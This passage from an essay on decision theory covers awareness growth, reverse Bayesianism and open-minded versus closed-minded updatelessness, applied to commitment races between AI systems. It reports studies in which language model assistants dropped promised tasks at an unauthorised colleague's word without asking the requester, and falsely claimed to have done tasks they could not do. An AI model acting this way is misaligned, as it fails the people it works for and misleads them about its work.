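In a 2019 draft of the same paper, they restrict the rule instead. The ratio of A to B must stay the same only if the growth in awareness is "evidentially irrelevant" to the comparison between them. As Mahtani sets out their definition, with N for the proposition that at least one of the new propositions is true, this means that one of two conditions holds:

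- A and B are both incompatible with N.
- P⁺(A | N) / P⁺(B | N) = P(A) / P(B).

The restricted rule allows the changes in the party and film examples, but in the film example it has no content. The new propositions there are that the language is easy and that it is hard. One of them must be true, so conditioning on N changes nothing. The second condition is then that the new ratio equals the old one, so the rule requires the ratio to stay the same whenever it stays the same.

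### The same probabilities with different answers

Mahtani gives two examples that cause trouble even for the restricted rule. In the first, a guest is staying with Bob, who rents a room from a landlord living in the same flat. She hears someone singing in the shower and assigns probability 0.5 to the singer being the landlord and 0.5 to the singer being Bob. Bob is the only tenant she has thought of, so she also assigns 0.5 to the singer being a tenant. Then it occurs to her that there may be another tenant.

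"Bob" and "a tenant" had equal probabilities, so the unrestricted rule requires them to stay equal, which gives the other tenant zero probability. Applying the rule only to propositions that exclude each other gives the same result. "Landlord" and "a tenant" exclude each other and together cover every case, so each must stay at 0.5. "Landlord" and "Bob" also exclude each other, so Bob must have 0.5 too, which leaves zero for the other tenant. The restricted rule does better. Neither the landlord nor Bob can be the other tenant, so their ratio must stay at 1 to 1, but the ratio of landlord to tenant may change. The guest can give the landlord 0.4, Bob 0.4 and the other tenant 0.2, which seems reasonable.

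The second example involves the toss of a fair ten-pence coin. An onlooker believes that the tails side always shows a lion, so she assigns probability 0.5 to heads, to tails, and to "it lands with a lion showing". She then becomes aware that some of these coins have Stonehenge on the tails side. The probabilities and logical relations are the same as in the shower example. The restricted rule requires heads and the lion to remain equally likely, so if she assigns Stonehenge any probability above zero, heads must fall below 0.5. But the coin is fair, and learning about a different engraving should not affect the chance of heads.

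| | Before | A reasonable change |
|---|---|---|
| Shower | landlord 0.5, Bob 0.5 | landlord 0.4, Bob 0.4, other tenant 0.2 |
| Coin | heads 0.5, lion 0.5 | heads 0.5, lion 0.4, Stonehenge 0.1 |

Mahtani concludes that no formal restriction on the ratio rule can give the right answer in both cases, because they do not differ in form. She attributes the difference to attitudes the agent already had towards the possibility before becoming aware of it. A guest on her first visit to what looks like shared accommodation would hardly be surprised to meet another tenant, while an old friend of the household would be astonished, even if neither had thought of the possibility before. Mahtani suggests that these dispositions may amount to unconscious probabilities, in which case many supposed examples of unawareness are not cases of unawareness. She does not extend this to radically new concepts.

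Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, keeps a version of the ratio rule by separating two stages. In awareness revision, the agent works out which of her new propositions correspond to which of her old ones. In belief extension, she assigns probabilities, and the ratio rule applies only at this stage. The guest in the flat had treated "Bob" and "a tenant" as one possibility and now has to separate them. If she matches the old possibility with Bob, the rule keeps Bob level with the landlord. If the onlooker matches her old possibility with tails and not with the lion, the rule keeps tails level with heads. So the rule can give the right answer in both cases, but the answer depends mainly on how the agent matches propositions in the first stage. Roussos proposes that agents should match propositions conservatively, keeping any reasoning about the structure of their possibilities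 that the discovery has not disturbed. He develops this for a special case and calls it a partial proposal.

The two agents also had different reasons for their probabilities. The onlooker assigned 0.5 to heads because the coin was fair, which has nothing to do with engravings. The guest assigned 0.5 to the landlord because there were two possible singers, and now there may be three. An agent that has stored only its prior probabilities, and not the reasons for them, cannot tell which way to revise them.

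### What the old probabilities recommend

Pettigrew, in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, approaches the question through the arguments that philosophers use to justify conditioning. One of these concerns accuracy. Measure the error of a probability by the square of its distance from the truth, which counts as 1 if the proposition is true and 0 if it is false. Suppose someone gives 1/3 each to her friend Jan being a liberal, a centrist and a conservative. Judged by those probabilities, the expected error of her 1/3 for "liberal" is

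1/3 × (2/3)² + 2/3 × (1/3)² = 2/9, or about 0.22.

If she moved to 1/2, her expected error would be 0.25, and every other figure is also worse than 1/3. When evidence rules out some possibilities, she stops caring about her accuracy in those cases, and the same kind of calculation then shows that conditioning has the lowest expected error. Now suppose she gets no evidence but learns that there are two kinds of liberal, ordoliberals and classical liberals. By her old probabilities, 1/3 is still the best figure for "liberal". Pettigrew calls this result Conservatism.

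Pettigrew does not accept it as a requirement. She spread her probability evenly over the three positions because she didn't know how common they were, and she still doesn't. She might therefore reasonably give 1/4 to each of the four positions she now recognises, as she would have done had she known of them at the start. "Liberal" then rises from 1/3 to 1/2. One could object that the two kinds of liberal are only subcategories. Pettigrew replies that which positions count as main categories depends partly on politics and doesn't show how many people hold them. That is true, but the number of labels doesn't show this either. If she had learned of ten kinds of liberal, an even spread would have raised "liberal" to 10/12.

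The accuracy argument gives no answer in an expansion. If Jan might also be a leftist, the old possibilities no longer cover everything, and the agent cannot use them to calculate an expected error. Other arguments for conditioning concern an agent's plans for responding to what she may learn, and these are weaker still. She cannot consciously plan how to respond to a particular new idea, because to make the plan she would already need to have the idea. If her plans are treated as dispositions instead, some of these arguments require her present probabilities to be an average of the ones she might come to have. But someone who meets this requirement and gives 1/2 to Jan being on the left could still drop to 5/12 on discovering a distinction within the left, as long as she would have risen to 7/12 on discovering one within the right.

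Pettigrew concludes that an agent's prior binds her only while she continues to see the world through it. New ideas often stop her from doing so, because she realises she would have started with different probabilities had she known of them. Usually this affects only some of her probabilities. Thinking of leftists may make her rethink Jan's politics, but not her estimate of how many white rhinos are left. Sometimes she ought to change her probabilities. If she kept 1/3 for each of the three original positions, she would be willing to pay £1 for each of three bets that return £3 if Jan is a liberal, a centrist or a conservative respectively. She would break even if one of them paid out and lose £3 if Jan was a leftist, with no chance of a gain.

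On Pettigrew's account, no norm determines when a prior stops being binding, which is a problem for an agent that is supposed to act on its prior. Two updateless agents could start with the same prior, think of the same new possibility and end up with different policies, and neither would be irrational on this account.

### Whether becoming aware is evidence

So far the agent has thought of the new possibility unprompted. In practice a person or event often prompts the idea, and the agent may learn from the prompt too. Suppose a neighbour asks the tenant, "Have you thought that he might sell?" The tenant can consider how well this idea fits what she already knows. She also learns that her neighbour raised it, which may be more likely if a sale is in prospect.

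It is possible to calculate the two effects separately. Suppose that, from the content of the idea alone, she would give the sale 0.1 and scale down the higher and the unchanged rent to 0.54 and 0.36. She thinks her neighbour would have asked with probability 0.6 if a sale were in prospect and 0.2 if it were not. Conditioning on the question then gives

P(sale | question) = (0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.25.

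The two rents end up with probabilities of 0.45 and 0.30. These are the same numbers as in the first example of the ratio rule, but more than half of the sale's probability now comes from the neighbour's behaviour. If the neighbour asks everyone this question whatever their landlord is doing, the sale's probability stays at 0.1. The ratio between the two rents stays the same only because she thinks the question is equally likely under both. If her neighbour were more inclined to ask when rents are rising, the ratio would change.

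Piermont (2021), in *Unforeseen Evidence*, provides a general model of such combined changes, which he calls extended Bayesianism. The agent first extends her old probabilities to her new, richer set of possibilities without altering any of them, and then conditions the result on what she has learned. In his example a patient gives 1/2 to disease A and 1/4 each to diseases B and C. His doctor tells him that C comes in two variants, C1 and C2, and that the tests have ruled out C2. The patient could not have conditioned on this beforehand, because he had no probability for C2. He now divides C's 1/4 between the variants, say equally:

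| | A | B | C1 | C2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extended prior | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| After ruling out C2 | 4/7 | 2/7 | 1/7 | 0 |

A is still twice as likely as B, and C as a whole has fallen from 1/4 to 1/7. The patient could have divided C differently, so his prior does not determine the exact result, but it does keep the probability of A between 1/2 and 2/3. Piermont also proves that an agent's betting follows Piermont's rule exactly when it satisfies this condition: she reverses her preference between two bets only if the new evidence has ruled out part of the event that now looks less attractive.

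The limits mostly disappear when every possibility the agent had in mind is partly compatible with the evidence and partly not. This happens when she becomes aware of a wholly new way in which things can differ and learns at once which alternative is true. Her old probabilities then allow almost any new ones, except that anything that had probability zero must keep it. Piermont calls such a discovery a paradigm shift.

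Piermont points out that an agent who becomes aware of something learns, even without a witness or a test result, that she used to be unaware of it. Sometimes that is informative. He imagines a card player who thinks his opponent must be irrational, because her moves make no sense under the rules he knows. The player then discovers that the game has two variants. Nobody has told him which one she is playing, or even what the rules of either are, but he now thinks it much more likely that she is playing sensibly by rules he doesn't know.

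The film-goer gets no new evidence when she thinks of the difficulty of the language, so by Piermont's rule her probability for a thriller should not change. Anyone who thinks it should change has to say that she is using her old knowledge of the owner as evidence for the first time. The obvious motive for this second step, which Steele and Stefánsson considered unmotivated, is that she can now see what her old knowledge is relevant to. But conditioning does not describe this kind of step. Mahtani observes that the same difficulty arises without any unawareness, for instance when a philosopher who has been considering three propositions for some time suddenly sees how they are related and changes her mind about one of them.

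### Dropping the prior

An agent may also have doubted her prior from the start. Schipper (2025), in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, shows that even a small doubt can produce behaviour that appears to violate the ratio rule. Suppose an agent is 90 per cent confident in a prior that gives proposition p a probability of 1/2, and 10 per cent confident in one that gives p a probability of 2/3. She acts on whichever prior she is most confident in, so she treats p as having probability 1/2.

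Now she becomes aware of a second proposition, q, and has to extend each prior to cover it. The ratio rule permits many extensions. Suppose she considers ten ways of extending the first prior and spreads her confidence evenly over them, so that each gets 9 per cent, but considers only one way of extending the second, which keeps its 10 per cent. She now has most confidence in the extension of the second prior, so her working probability for p jumps from 1/2 to 2/3, even though she has followed the ratio rule both with each prior and with her confidence in them. This can happen however small her initial doubt about the first prior is, if she divides her confidence in it among enough extensions.

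The jump depends on her acting on a single favourite prior. If she averaged over the priors instead, the probability of p would be 0.9 × 1/2 + 0.1 × 2/3, or about 0.517, both before and after. Picking a favourite also makes the result depend on how many versions of each prior she distinguishes, which seems a poor reason to change her mind about p. Schipper presents the procedure as a generalisation of reverse Bayesianism that may suit transformative experiences and ideas, after which a person might reasonably reconsider her starting point. He still expects the ordinary rule to be very useful in economics, because it lets economists compare relative probabilities across levels of awareness.

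### A laboratory test

Whether people actually follow the ratio rule is hard to test, because an experimenter cannot ask participants beforehand about an event they are not supposed to have thought of. In *Reverse Bayesianism*, the economists Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2020) ran two preregistered experiments in which something unforeseen happened. They compared the relative probabilities participants gave to the familiar events with those the rule requires, and found no systematic deviation. Participants also did not seem to expect an unknown event when they could not reasonably have foreseen one.

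The published version, *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events* (2025), adds that participants kept to the rule when the changed situation still contained elements of the old one. But when a change of regime was possible, they eventually gave up their model of the old world and adopted a completely different view of what might happen. This fits Pettigrew's description of a prior losing its authority better than it fits any rule about ratios.

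In an earlier experiment, Ma and Schipper tested the assumption that people's attitudes to risk stay the same when they become aware of new outcomes in a lottery. The researchers could not reject the assumption either, though the added outcomes were not the kind that would change anyone's outlook.

Finding no systematic deviation from the rule does not establish that individuals follow it, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. In Becker and colleagues' experiments, the unforeseen event also occurred, so participants gained evidence along with the new idea, and the results cannot isolate the idea's effect. Experiments of this kind can show that ordinary people are able to follow the rule when the new situation resembles the old one, but not that people ought to keep their ratios. Similarly, common mistakes with conditional probabilities do not show that conditioning is wrong.

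## Revising the prior and choosing the policy again

Macé and colleagues propose open-minded updatelessness, in which an agent that thinks of a new possibility corrects its prior and then chooses its policy again. The agent still does not condition on anything it has observed.

### Open-minded priors

Macé and colleagues use "time 0" for the moment when the agent became updateless, with whatever knowledge it had by then. An agent has open-minded priors if, whenever its awareness grows, it replaces its prior with the one it should have had at time 0 over everything it can now conceive of. The agent uses its current judgment and wider awareness to decide what that prior should have been.

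In the earlier example, the agent first thinks of No-mega, who rewards those who would refuse Omega, when Omega is already asking for the money. The agent now works out what probability it should have given, before the toss, to meeting No-mega. If that probability is 0.1, a policy of paying was worth 450 × 0.9 = 405 dollars and a policy of refusing was worth 1,000 × 0.1 = 100, so the agent pays. If it is 0.4, the figures are 270 and 400, so the agent refuses. In both cases it ignores the facts that the coin landed tails and that it met Omega and not No-mega, whereas an updateful agent uses both facts and refuses either way.

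Macé and colleagues then define the version of open-minded updatelessness that they favour, which they call ex ante optimal. An agent satisfies it if, every time its awareness grows, two things are true:

- It has open-minded priors.
- It begins to follow the policy that is best by those priors, out of the policies that are still available. A policy is available if it prescribes everything the agent has actually done so far.

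The restriction to available policies matters once the agent has begun to act. Suppose the tenant turned down her landlord's offer to sell her the flat in January, because her policy was to rent for two years and then look for a house. In June it occurs to her that the landlord might sell the flat to someone else. The best policy under the prior she now thinks she should have had may have been to accept the offer and then put in a new kitchen. But she did not accept it, so ordering the kitchen now would be absurd. She looks instead for the best policy among those that begin with turning the offer down.

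### Chicken against a driver who always dares

Macé and colleagues work through their proposal in the game of Chicken in which a predictor moves first but foresees Alice's policy. Alice gets 0 if only she dares (keeps going), −1 if only the predictor dares, and −10 if both dare and crash.

We start with an Alice who has thought of everything. She knows that there are two types of predictor. A normal one does whatever is best for him, given what he foresees, while a "crazy" one dares whatever her policy is. She gives the crazy type a prior probability of p. We write her policy as two letters, the first for what she does if he swerves and the second for what she does if he dares. She gains nothing by swerving after he has swerved, which leaves dd and ds.

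| Policy | Against a normal predictor | Against a crazy predictor | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| dd | he swerves, she gets 0 | they crash, she gets −10 | −10p |
| ds | he dares, she gets −1 | he dares, she gets −1 | −1 |

The policy ds is better when −1 is greater than −10p, which means when p is greater than 1/10.

This threshold applies to the probability Alice had before she saw anything. Suppose p is 0.05, so that dd is worth −0.5 and is the better policy. If she follows it and sees the predictor dare, she can be certain that he is crazy, because a normal predictor would have swerved. She still keeps going and crashes, as any updateless agent following this policy would, open-minded or not.

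Macé and colleagues call any predictor who dares regardless "crazy", even one who is not irrational. They include a driver who dares by mistake, one who wrongly expects Alice to swerve, and one who would rather crash than give way. They grant that such drivers may be rare, but think the same problem is more likely to arise in bargaining between agents with different ideas of fairness.

Now suppose that Alice has not thought of crazy predictors when the game begins. If her history includes her awareness, there are three possibilities:

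- h1: she has seen the predictor swerve and is aware only of the normal type.
- h2: she has seen him dare and is aware only of the normal type.
- h3: she has seen him dare and is aware of both types.

Macé and colleagues assume that seeing a dare gives Alice the idea of a crazy predictor, though they note that she might instead have wondered whether her senses had deceived her. Given this assumption, h2 is a situation Alice imagines beforehand, when she considers what she would do if the predictor dared, and it never actually occurs.

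A full policy now has three letters, one for each history. At the start Alice can specify only the first two, and she chooses dd because she is sure the predictor will foresee it and swerve. The predictor is aware of everything and foresees what Alice will do at h3, even though she cannot yet conceive of being there.

Suppose she would dare at h3, so her full policy is ddd. A normal predictor foresees this and swerves. Alice gets 0, and the idea of a crazy predictor never occurs to her. Suppose instead that she would swerve at h3, so her policy is dds. A normal predictor then dares, because he knows that daring will make her think of a crazy predictor and that she will then swerve. She gets −1. A crazy predictor dares in either case, so she gets −10 with ddd and −1 with dds.

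The policy ddd is therefore still worth −10p and dds is still worth −1, but p is now the probability Alice *should* have given the crazy type at time 0. When she sees a dare and thinks of crazy predictors, she should swerve if p is above 1/10 and keep going if it is below. If p is 0.3, for example, dds does 1 worse than ddd against a normal predictor (probability 0.7) and 9 better against a crazy one (probability 0.3), for an expected gain of 2.7 − 0.7 = 2.

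These are the choices Alice would have made if she had thought of crazy predictors from the beginning, which is the main attraction of the proposal. An Alice who kept her original policy would dare at every value of p, and an updateful Alice would swerve after every dare. However, open-mindedness lets a normal predictor profit by giving Alice the idea that makes her swerve. Macé and colleagues define an alternative in which Alice does not revise in such cases, but reject it because daring is the worse policy by her own revised prior.

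### Deferring to a more aware self

One reason for a committed agent to let a later self reopen the choice is that the later self knows of more possibilities and is otherwise just as good a judge. An agent that recognises at time 0 that its awareness is limited can defer to that self, much as a person defers to someone who has considered a problem more fully.

Steele and Stefánsson develop an argument of this kind for beliefs and preferences in general. They imagine someone deciding whether to go to the beach. She gives probability 0.4 to sun, 0.4 to cloud and 0.2 to some other weather that she has not thought of, which happens to be mist. Suppose she expects that once she has thought of it, she will give sun only 0.3. Her later self will have the same evidence and be just as rational, so she has no reason to hold on to 0.4 and should move to 0.3 now. Their principle, Awareness Reflection,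 requires her present probability for any proposition A to be the average of the probabilities she might come to have, weighted by how likely she thinks each of them is:

P(A) = P(P₁⁺) × P₁⁺(A) + P(P₂⁺) × P₂⁺(A) + …

Here P₁⁺, P₂⁺ and so on are the sets of probabilities she might hold when she is more aware, and P(P₁⁺) is her current probability that she will hold the first set.

If she violates the principle, a bookmaker can make money from her. She would pay 40 cents today for a ticket that pays a dollar if it is sunny, and would sell it back for 30 cents once she had thought of mist, so she would lose 10 cents whatever the weather. If she is unsure what her later probability will be, the bookmaker can add side bets on that and still guarantee a profit.

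Awareness Reflection allows her to expect a change of mind, as long as the possible changes balance out. She might think it equally likely that she will end up with 0.6 for sun and 0.2 for cloud, or the reverse. Both averages are still 0.4, even though she is certain that one kind of weather will become three times as probable as the other. An agent can therefore defer to its more aware self without expecting that self to follow reverse Bayesianism, which requires preserving the old ratios.

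Steele and Stefánsson make a similar argument about preferences. If the beachgoer prefers the beach now but predicts that she will prefer to stay at home once she is more aware, she should be willing to pay to stop herself from staying at home. They consider it irrational to pay to act on a poorer understanding of one's situation. They contrast her with a man who has a vasectomy while his children are small, because he fears that he will want another child once he has forgotten the sleepless nights. He has good reason to bind himself, since he understands the matter better now than he will later.

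An updateless agent cannot accept this argument without qualification, because it is often willing to commit to not acting on what it later learns. In the counterfactual mugging, an agent that pays to be bound before the toss is paying not to act on the news that the coin has landed tails. If paying to act on less information were always irrational, updateless choice would be irrational too.

We can rescue the argument by distinguishing new evidence from new possibilities. An agent that conditions on tails ignores heads and chooses what is best given tails. An agent that thinks of No-mega still evaluates whole policies from its standpoint before the toss, but with one more possibility included. Its earlier and later selves are trying to solve the same problem, and the later self has a more complete list of possibilities. An updateless agent can therefore consistently defer to a later self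 that has thought of No-mega while refusing to defer to one that has only seen how the coin landed.

This deference has limits. Steele and Stefánsson apply their principles only when greater awareness is the sole change. They exclude what they call epistemic interferences, such as mind-altering drugs or an experience so transformative that it leaves a person with a different outlook that is neither better nor worse. Macé and colleagues likewise think that an agent might decide to stop being open-minded if it expected to end up with beliefs or preferences that it does not now endorse. An agent might also fix its policy permanently because choosing again may take too much computation, they suggest, or because other agents may respond better to a fixed policy, for example if they can simulate it more easily.

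Alice also differs from the beachgoer, who suspects that she has missed a kind of weather and can form expectations about her later opinions. Alice is certain at the start that the predictor is normal, so she does not have a more aware future self in mind to defer to. By the time she reaches h3, she is the more aware self, and can only judge in retrospect that her first prior was inadequate. Awareness Reflection does not tell her what prior should replace it, and Steele and Stefánsson deny that any general rule of rationality does. Their argument therefore supports an agent that adopts open-mindedness in advance, because it suspects that its list of possibilities is incomplete, more directly than it supports one that is taken by surprise. Macé and colleagues acknowledge that their framework would have to be extended to describe what an agent expects its later, more aware self to believe.

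Deference might also extend to an agent's values. Steele and Stefánsson (2022), in *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*, discuss a woman who is deciding whether to have a child and cannot specify everything about parenthood that would matter to her. They suggest that she ask how someone with her beliefs and preferences, but with the awareness that parenthood brings, would judge the outcome. If she thinks there is a 0.7 chance that this person would value it at 10 and a 0.3 chance that this person would value it at −20, she should now value it at 7 − 6 = 1. Macé and colleagues leave open whether an updateless agent should be open-minded about its values as well as its prior.

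### Thinking after committing

The race to commit rewards agents for binding themselves early and can make them afraid to keep thinking. An agent could protect itself by keeping its first policy whatever it thinks of later, but it would then be permanently acting on a prior formed in ignorance.

Open-mindedness is meant to remove the need for this choice. Suppose Alice commits to dd on Monday, before she has thought of crazy predictors. On Tuesday, at her desk, she thinks of them, concludes that she should have given them a prior of 0.3, and switches to ds. She didn't have to finish her list of possible opponents before committing, and committing early did her no harm unless she met a predictor on Monday. In the meantime, she won't abandon her policy because of anything she merely observes, but only if she thinks of something that would have led her to choose differently in the first place.

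This matters most if the agents are powerful AI systems, the main concern of Macé and colleagues. The Center on Long-Term Risk, whose website hosts their proposal, describes how early commitments could go wrong in a research agenda on bargaining between AIs. Two AIs might each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of some contested resource. If verifying each other's actions takes time, both may do this before either learns that the demands are incompatible.

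The Center on Long-Term Risk hopes that AIs will avoid the harm from such conflicts through safe Pareto improvements. These are changes to the way agents bargain that leave all of them better off, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. For instance, two AIs might agree to simulate a war if their negotiations fail, and to accept the result instead of fighting. The Center worries that early AIs will hastily make crude commitments that rule out such schemes.

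An AI that made its demand before it had conceived of simulated wars is in much the same position as Alice. If it is open-minded, it can work out whether it would have committed to such a scheme had it thought of one, and adopt the scheme if so, provided that policy is still available. Once it has built a successor that will demand 60 per cent whatever happens, its later ideas make no difference, just as a driver who has actually thrown away her steering wheel gains nothing by thinking of crazy predictors. Open-mindedness helps agents whose commitments are dispositions to choose in certain ways, and who have not yet done anything irreversible.

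### What the proposal takes as given

Alice's choice depends on whether her revised prior is above or below 1/10. The proposal does not supply that prior, because Macé and colleagues treat a theory of how to set priors as an input. They suggest that an agent might have principles for assigning probabilities to any set of possibilities, and reapply them each time the set grows. If Alice spread probability evenly over types of opponent, she would give the crazy type 1/2 and swerve, though they call this example unrealistic. She might do better to consider how evolution or some similar process shapes the way her opponents reason, and how often it produces drivers who never give way. If that led her to a prior of 0.02, she would keep going.

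Reverse Bayesianism does not determine which of these answers is right, because it leaves the probability of a new possibility open. A complete solution would be a procedure for setting priors in every awareness state, perhaps by giving more weight to simpler or more natural hypotheses. Macé and colleagues expect that such a procedure will often be too demanding to compute, but think it might be a useful place to start.

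The proposal also needs to handle logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about things that follow from what one already knows, such as whether some very large number is prime. Suppose Omega uses a mathematical statement instead of a coin, and the agent first thinks of the statement when it sees a proof of it. Open-mindedness requires the agent to set the proof aside and find the probability it should have given the statement at time 0. That probability is unclear, because an ideal reasoner would have given a provable statement probability 1 from the start. All theories that rely on priors over logical statements face this difficulty. Macé and colleagues also leave open what it means to suppose that a logical truth is false, and whether an updateless agent should update on proofs.

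Finally, an agent may discover a better principle for setting priors without thinking of any new possibility. Suppose Alice already knows about both types of predictor and has assigned each a probability of 1/2. She then reads a convincing argument that an even spread is arbitrary, because the result depends on how finely she divides the types. Her old prior now seems naive to her, although she has not thought of any new type. The definition requires her to choose again only when she becomes aware of new possibilities, so it does not specify what she should do in this case.

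Macé and colleagues think it plausible that agents should be able to revisit their commitments in such cases. They want to extend their framework to allow this, though they are unsure whether better principles exist. An extension would have to specify which changes of principle count as improvements. Otherwise, an agent that came to dislike its policy could look for a principle under which that policy had never been the best, and a rival who knew this would have little reason to take the agent's commitments seriously.

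## Keeping the original commitment

An agent can rule out such second thoughts by keeping its original policy even when it later thinks of new possibilities. Macé and colleagues call this closed-minded updatelessness. If a closed-minded Alice sees the predictor dare, she keeps going, as if she had never thought of a crazy predictor. Macé and colleagues consider this clearly undesirable when the original prior left out something important, but a fixed policy also has advantages.

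### What a fixed policy offers

A closed-minded agent is dynamically consistent, because it never undoes an earlier plan, and it is also easy to predict. If Alice is closed-minded, her rival needs to know only her original policy to predict what she will do after a dare, whereas if she is open-minded, he has to know which ideas will occur to her and what prior she will then think she should have had. He also cannot talk a closed-minded Alice out of a threat or a promise by pointing to something she overlooked.

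People who rely on an agent have good reason to want one that others cannot talk out of its commitments. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, tested six language models as assistants in a workplace chat. Someone asked the assistant to do a task once a condition was met, such as booking a room when the agenda was final, and the assistant promised to do it. When a colleague told the assistant not to bother, Qwen3.8-27B dropped the promise in 89 per cent of runs and GPT-6.1 Sol in 83 per cent, mostly without asking the person who had requested the task.

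Smaller models often made the opposite mistake. When the person who had requested the task cancelled it, Qwen3.5-9B still carried it out in 69 per cent of runs. An agent that never dropped a promise would do this every time. A closed-minded agent need not, because its policy can include exceptions from the start, such as "book the room unless she cancels", although it can't add exceptions later. Wei and colleagues found that a paragraph of instructions on who may cancel reduced how often GPT-6.1 Sol gave in to unauthorised cancellations, including mere hints, from 28 to 1 per cent.

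Ignorance can make commitment more valuable. In *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (2026), a proposer puts together a basket of policies and is tempted to pick those that suit him. The responder may have to accept or reject the basket without being informed about it. If she would otherwise sometimes accept when uninformed, she does better by committing to refuse in that case, because the proposer then moderates his proposals more often. When baskets are large, this commitment may raise her payoff from almost nothing to a great deal. This is probably the best argument for committing before one knows much. But the responder is uncertain rather than unaware, since she knows what information she lacks and can allow for it when choosing her commitment.

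### Whether revoking a commitment gives up its value

In the discussion of the 2023 proposal, one reader objected that an agent gives up value by keeping any means of revoking a commitment. If Alice is sure that the other driver is rational and has not yet committed, she should commit to daring. Keeping a way out can then only hurt her, since he will dare if he expects her to use it. In this reader's view, if Alice backs down, she has given too much weight to crazy opponents.

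Macé and colleagues replied that we should evaluate her policy using the prior she should have had, given everything she is now aware of. If that prior gives the crazy type a probability of 0.2, swerving is the better policy, because the threshold is 0.1.

| Policy | Against a normal predictor (0.8) | Against a crazy predictor (0.2) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always dare | 0 | −10 | −2 |
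| Swerve after a dare | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The objection is correct about normal predictors, but a closed-minded Alice gains less against them than she loses against crazy ones. Her ignorance of crazy predictors when she committed is not a good reason to keep the commitment. She knows about them now, and is about to crash because of a policy she would not have chosen if she had thought of them earlier.

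The reader also objected that Alice's results depend on how common crazy opponents actually are, and this is harder to answer. Suppose only 2 per cent of predictors are crazy. Always daring then brings −0.2 on average and swerving after a dare brings −1, so if Alice had revised her prior to 0.2, she would have done better to ignore her new idea. Open-mindedness requires her to use the prior she should have had, but in practice she can only use the one she *thinks* she should have had. A fixed policy would prevent her from making bad revisions as well as good ones.

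How much this protection is worth depends on how reliable her revisions are compared with her original choice. In a commitment race, she has reason to distrust the original choice because she made it in a hurry. There may also be many "crazy" opponents because, as the reader noted, a normal driver who commits first behaves the same way.

Fixed commitments on both sides need not lead to conflict. *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (Pei, 2025) studies repeated bargaining between players who can make it very hard for themselves to back down, for example by burning bridges or making public announcements. Both get nothing in any period when their demands are incompatible. But when the cost of committing is close to zero and the players are very patient, there are equilibria in which both nearly always commit to demanding half. Pei's players understand the game they are playing,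 including how past agreements affect later bargaining. The two AI systems that go to war over different ideas of fairness lack this shared understanding, and if both are closed-minded, they cannot use it even if they acquire it later.

### When the plan cannot be carried out

Closed-mindedness sometimes doesn't determine what an agent should do. Macé and colleagues describe an agent who plans an action and then discovers a rule that makes it impossible. The same happens to the tenant if she has committed to renting her flat for two more years and the landlord sells it to someone who is legally entitled to move in at once. She cannot carry on as if she had never thought of a sale, because the flat is no longer available.

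Macé and colleagues don't regard this as a serious problem, and suggest two ways to fix the view. The agent could be open-minded in just these cases, or it could follow the possible policy closest to the original one by some measure. That measure is hard to choose. Renting a similar flat nearby preserves the tenant's plan to rent, while buying a flat in the same building preserves her plan to stay there, and she had no reason to rank these before she thought of the sale.

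Both patches also make the agent harder to predict. With the first, a rival has to foresee how the agent would revise its prior whenever its plan becomes impossible, the kind of knowledge closed-mindedness was supposed to make unnecessary. With the second, the rival has to know how the agent measures closeness.

AI systems already make commitments they cannot keep. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, gave language models requests such as "remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning". A chatbot without a scheduling tool cannot do this, because it won't run again until the user writes. When four small open-weight models had no tools and were not told about this limitation, they promised something they could not do, or falsely claimed to have done it, in 45.9 per cent of their responses. A short statement of the facts cut the failures nearly in half. GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only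 4.4 per cent of its responses.

Tang and colleagues can detect such promises as soon as a model makes them by comparing them with the model's tools. The same check would save a closed-minded agent from some impossible plans, but only if the checker knows about the obstacle. Comparing the tenant's plan with a list of risks that left out a sale would not have revealed the problem.

### What others must know before they rely on a commitment

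An agent can be committed without being closed-minded. Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* defines the ability to commit as the ability to make others' model of one's future behaviour match one's own. The model may be probabilistic, and it may include what the agent will do under various conditions. By this definition, Alice can commit as well when she is open-minded as when she is closed-minded, provided her rival can foresee all her revisions. If he knows that she would assign the crazy type a probability of only 0.05 once she thought of it, he knows that she would still dare, so he swerves.

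To rely on a revisable commitment, others therefore need to know what would lead the agent to choose again and what it would then choose. In particular, they need to know whether it responds only to new possibilities or also to ordinary observations, because an agent that responds to observations will give in to anyone who moves first. They also need some idea of which possibilities it has yet to think of and how it sets its priors. This is a lot to know about another agent, so they will usually have to work with probabilities.

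How certain a rival must be that a threat will be carried out before it deters him depends on what is at stake. Suppose Alice's rival can no longer predict her perfectly, and thinks she will swerve with probability q if he dares. He gets −1 if he swerves. If he dares, he gets 0 if she swerves and −10 if she doesn't, for an average of −10(1 − q). He therefore dares only if q is above 0.9. Her threat to keep going can deter him even if he thinks she will probably abandon it, because a crash would be so bad for him.

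A promise may need much more credibility than this. Suppose someone who relies on a promise gains 1 if the other party keeps it and loses 10 if the other party breaks it. She should rely on it only if the chance that the other party will keep it is above 10/11, or about 0.91. A small chance that the agent will think of a reason to back out can therefore make its promises useless while leaving its threats effective.

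An agent gains nothing from being firmly committed if others cannot tell that it is. Li (2026), in *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless*, shows how severe this problem can be with the example of a borrower who offers an investor an interest rate r. The investor decides how much to invest, i, and the borrower receives 2 for each unit he invests. She can then repay i + ri and keep i − ri, or default and lose her existing assets to a court. The more assets she has, the less tempted she is to default. If the investor is sure she will repay, he invests i = r.

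If the investor knows the borrower's assets, a borrower with assets of 0.75 or more can offer a rate of 0.5. He invests 0.5, she repays 0.75, and she gains 0.25. A borrower with assets of only 0.1 would default on that loan. Her best credible offer is a rate of about 0.092, which gains her about 0.083.

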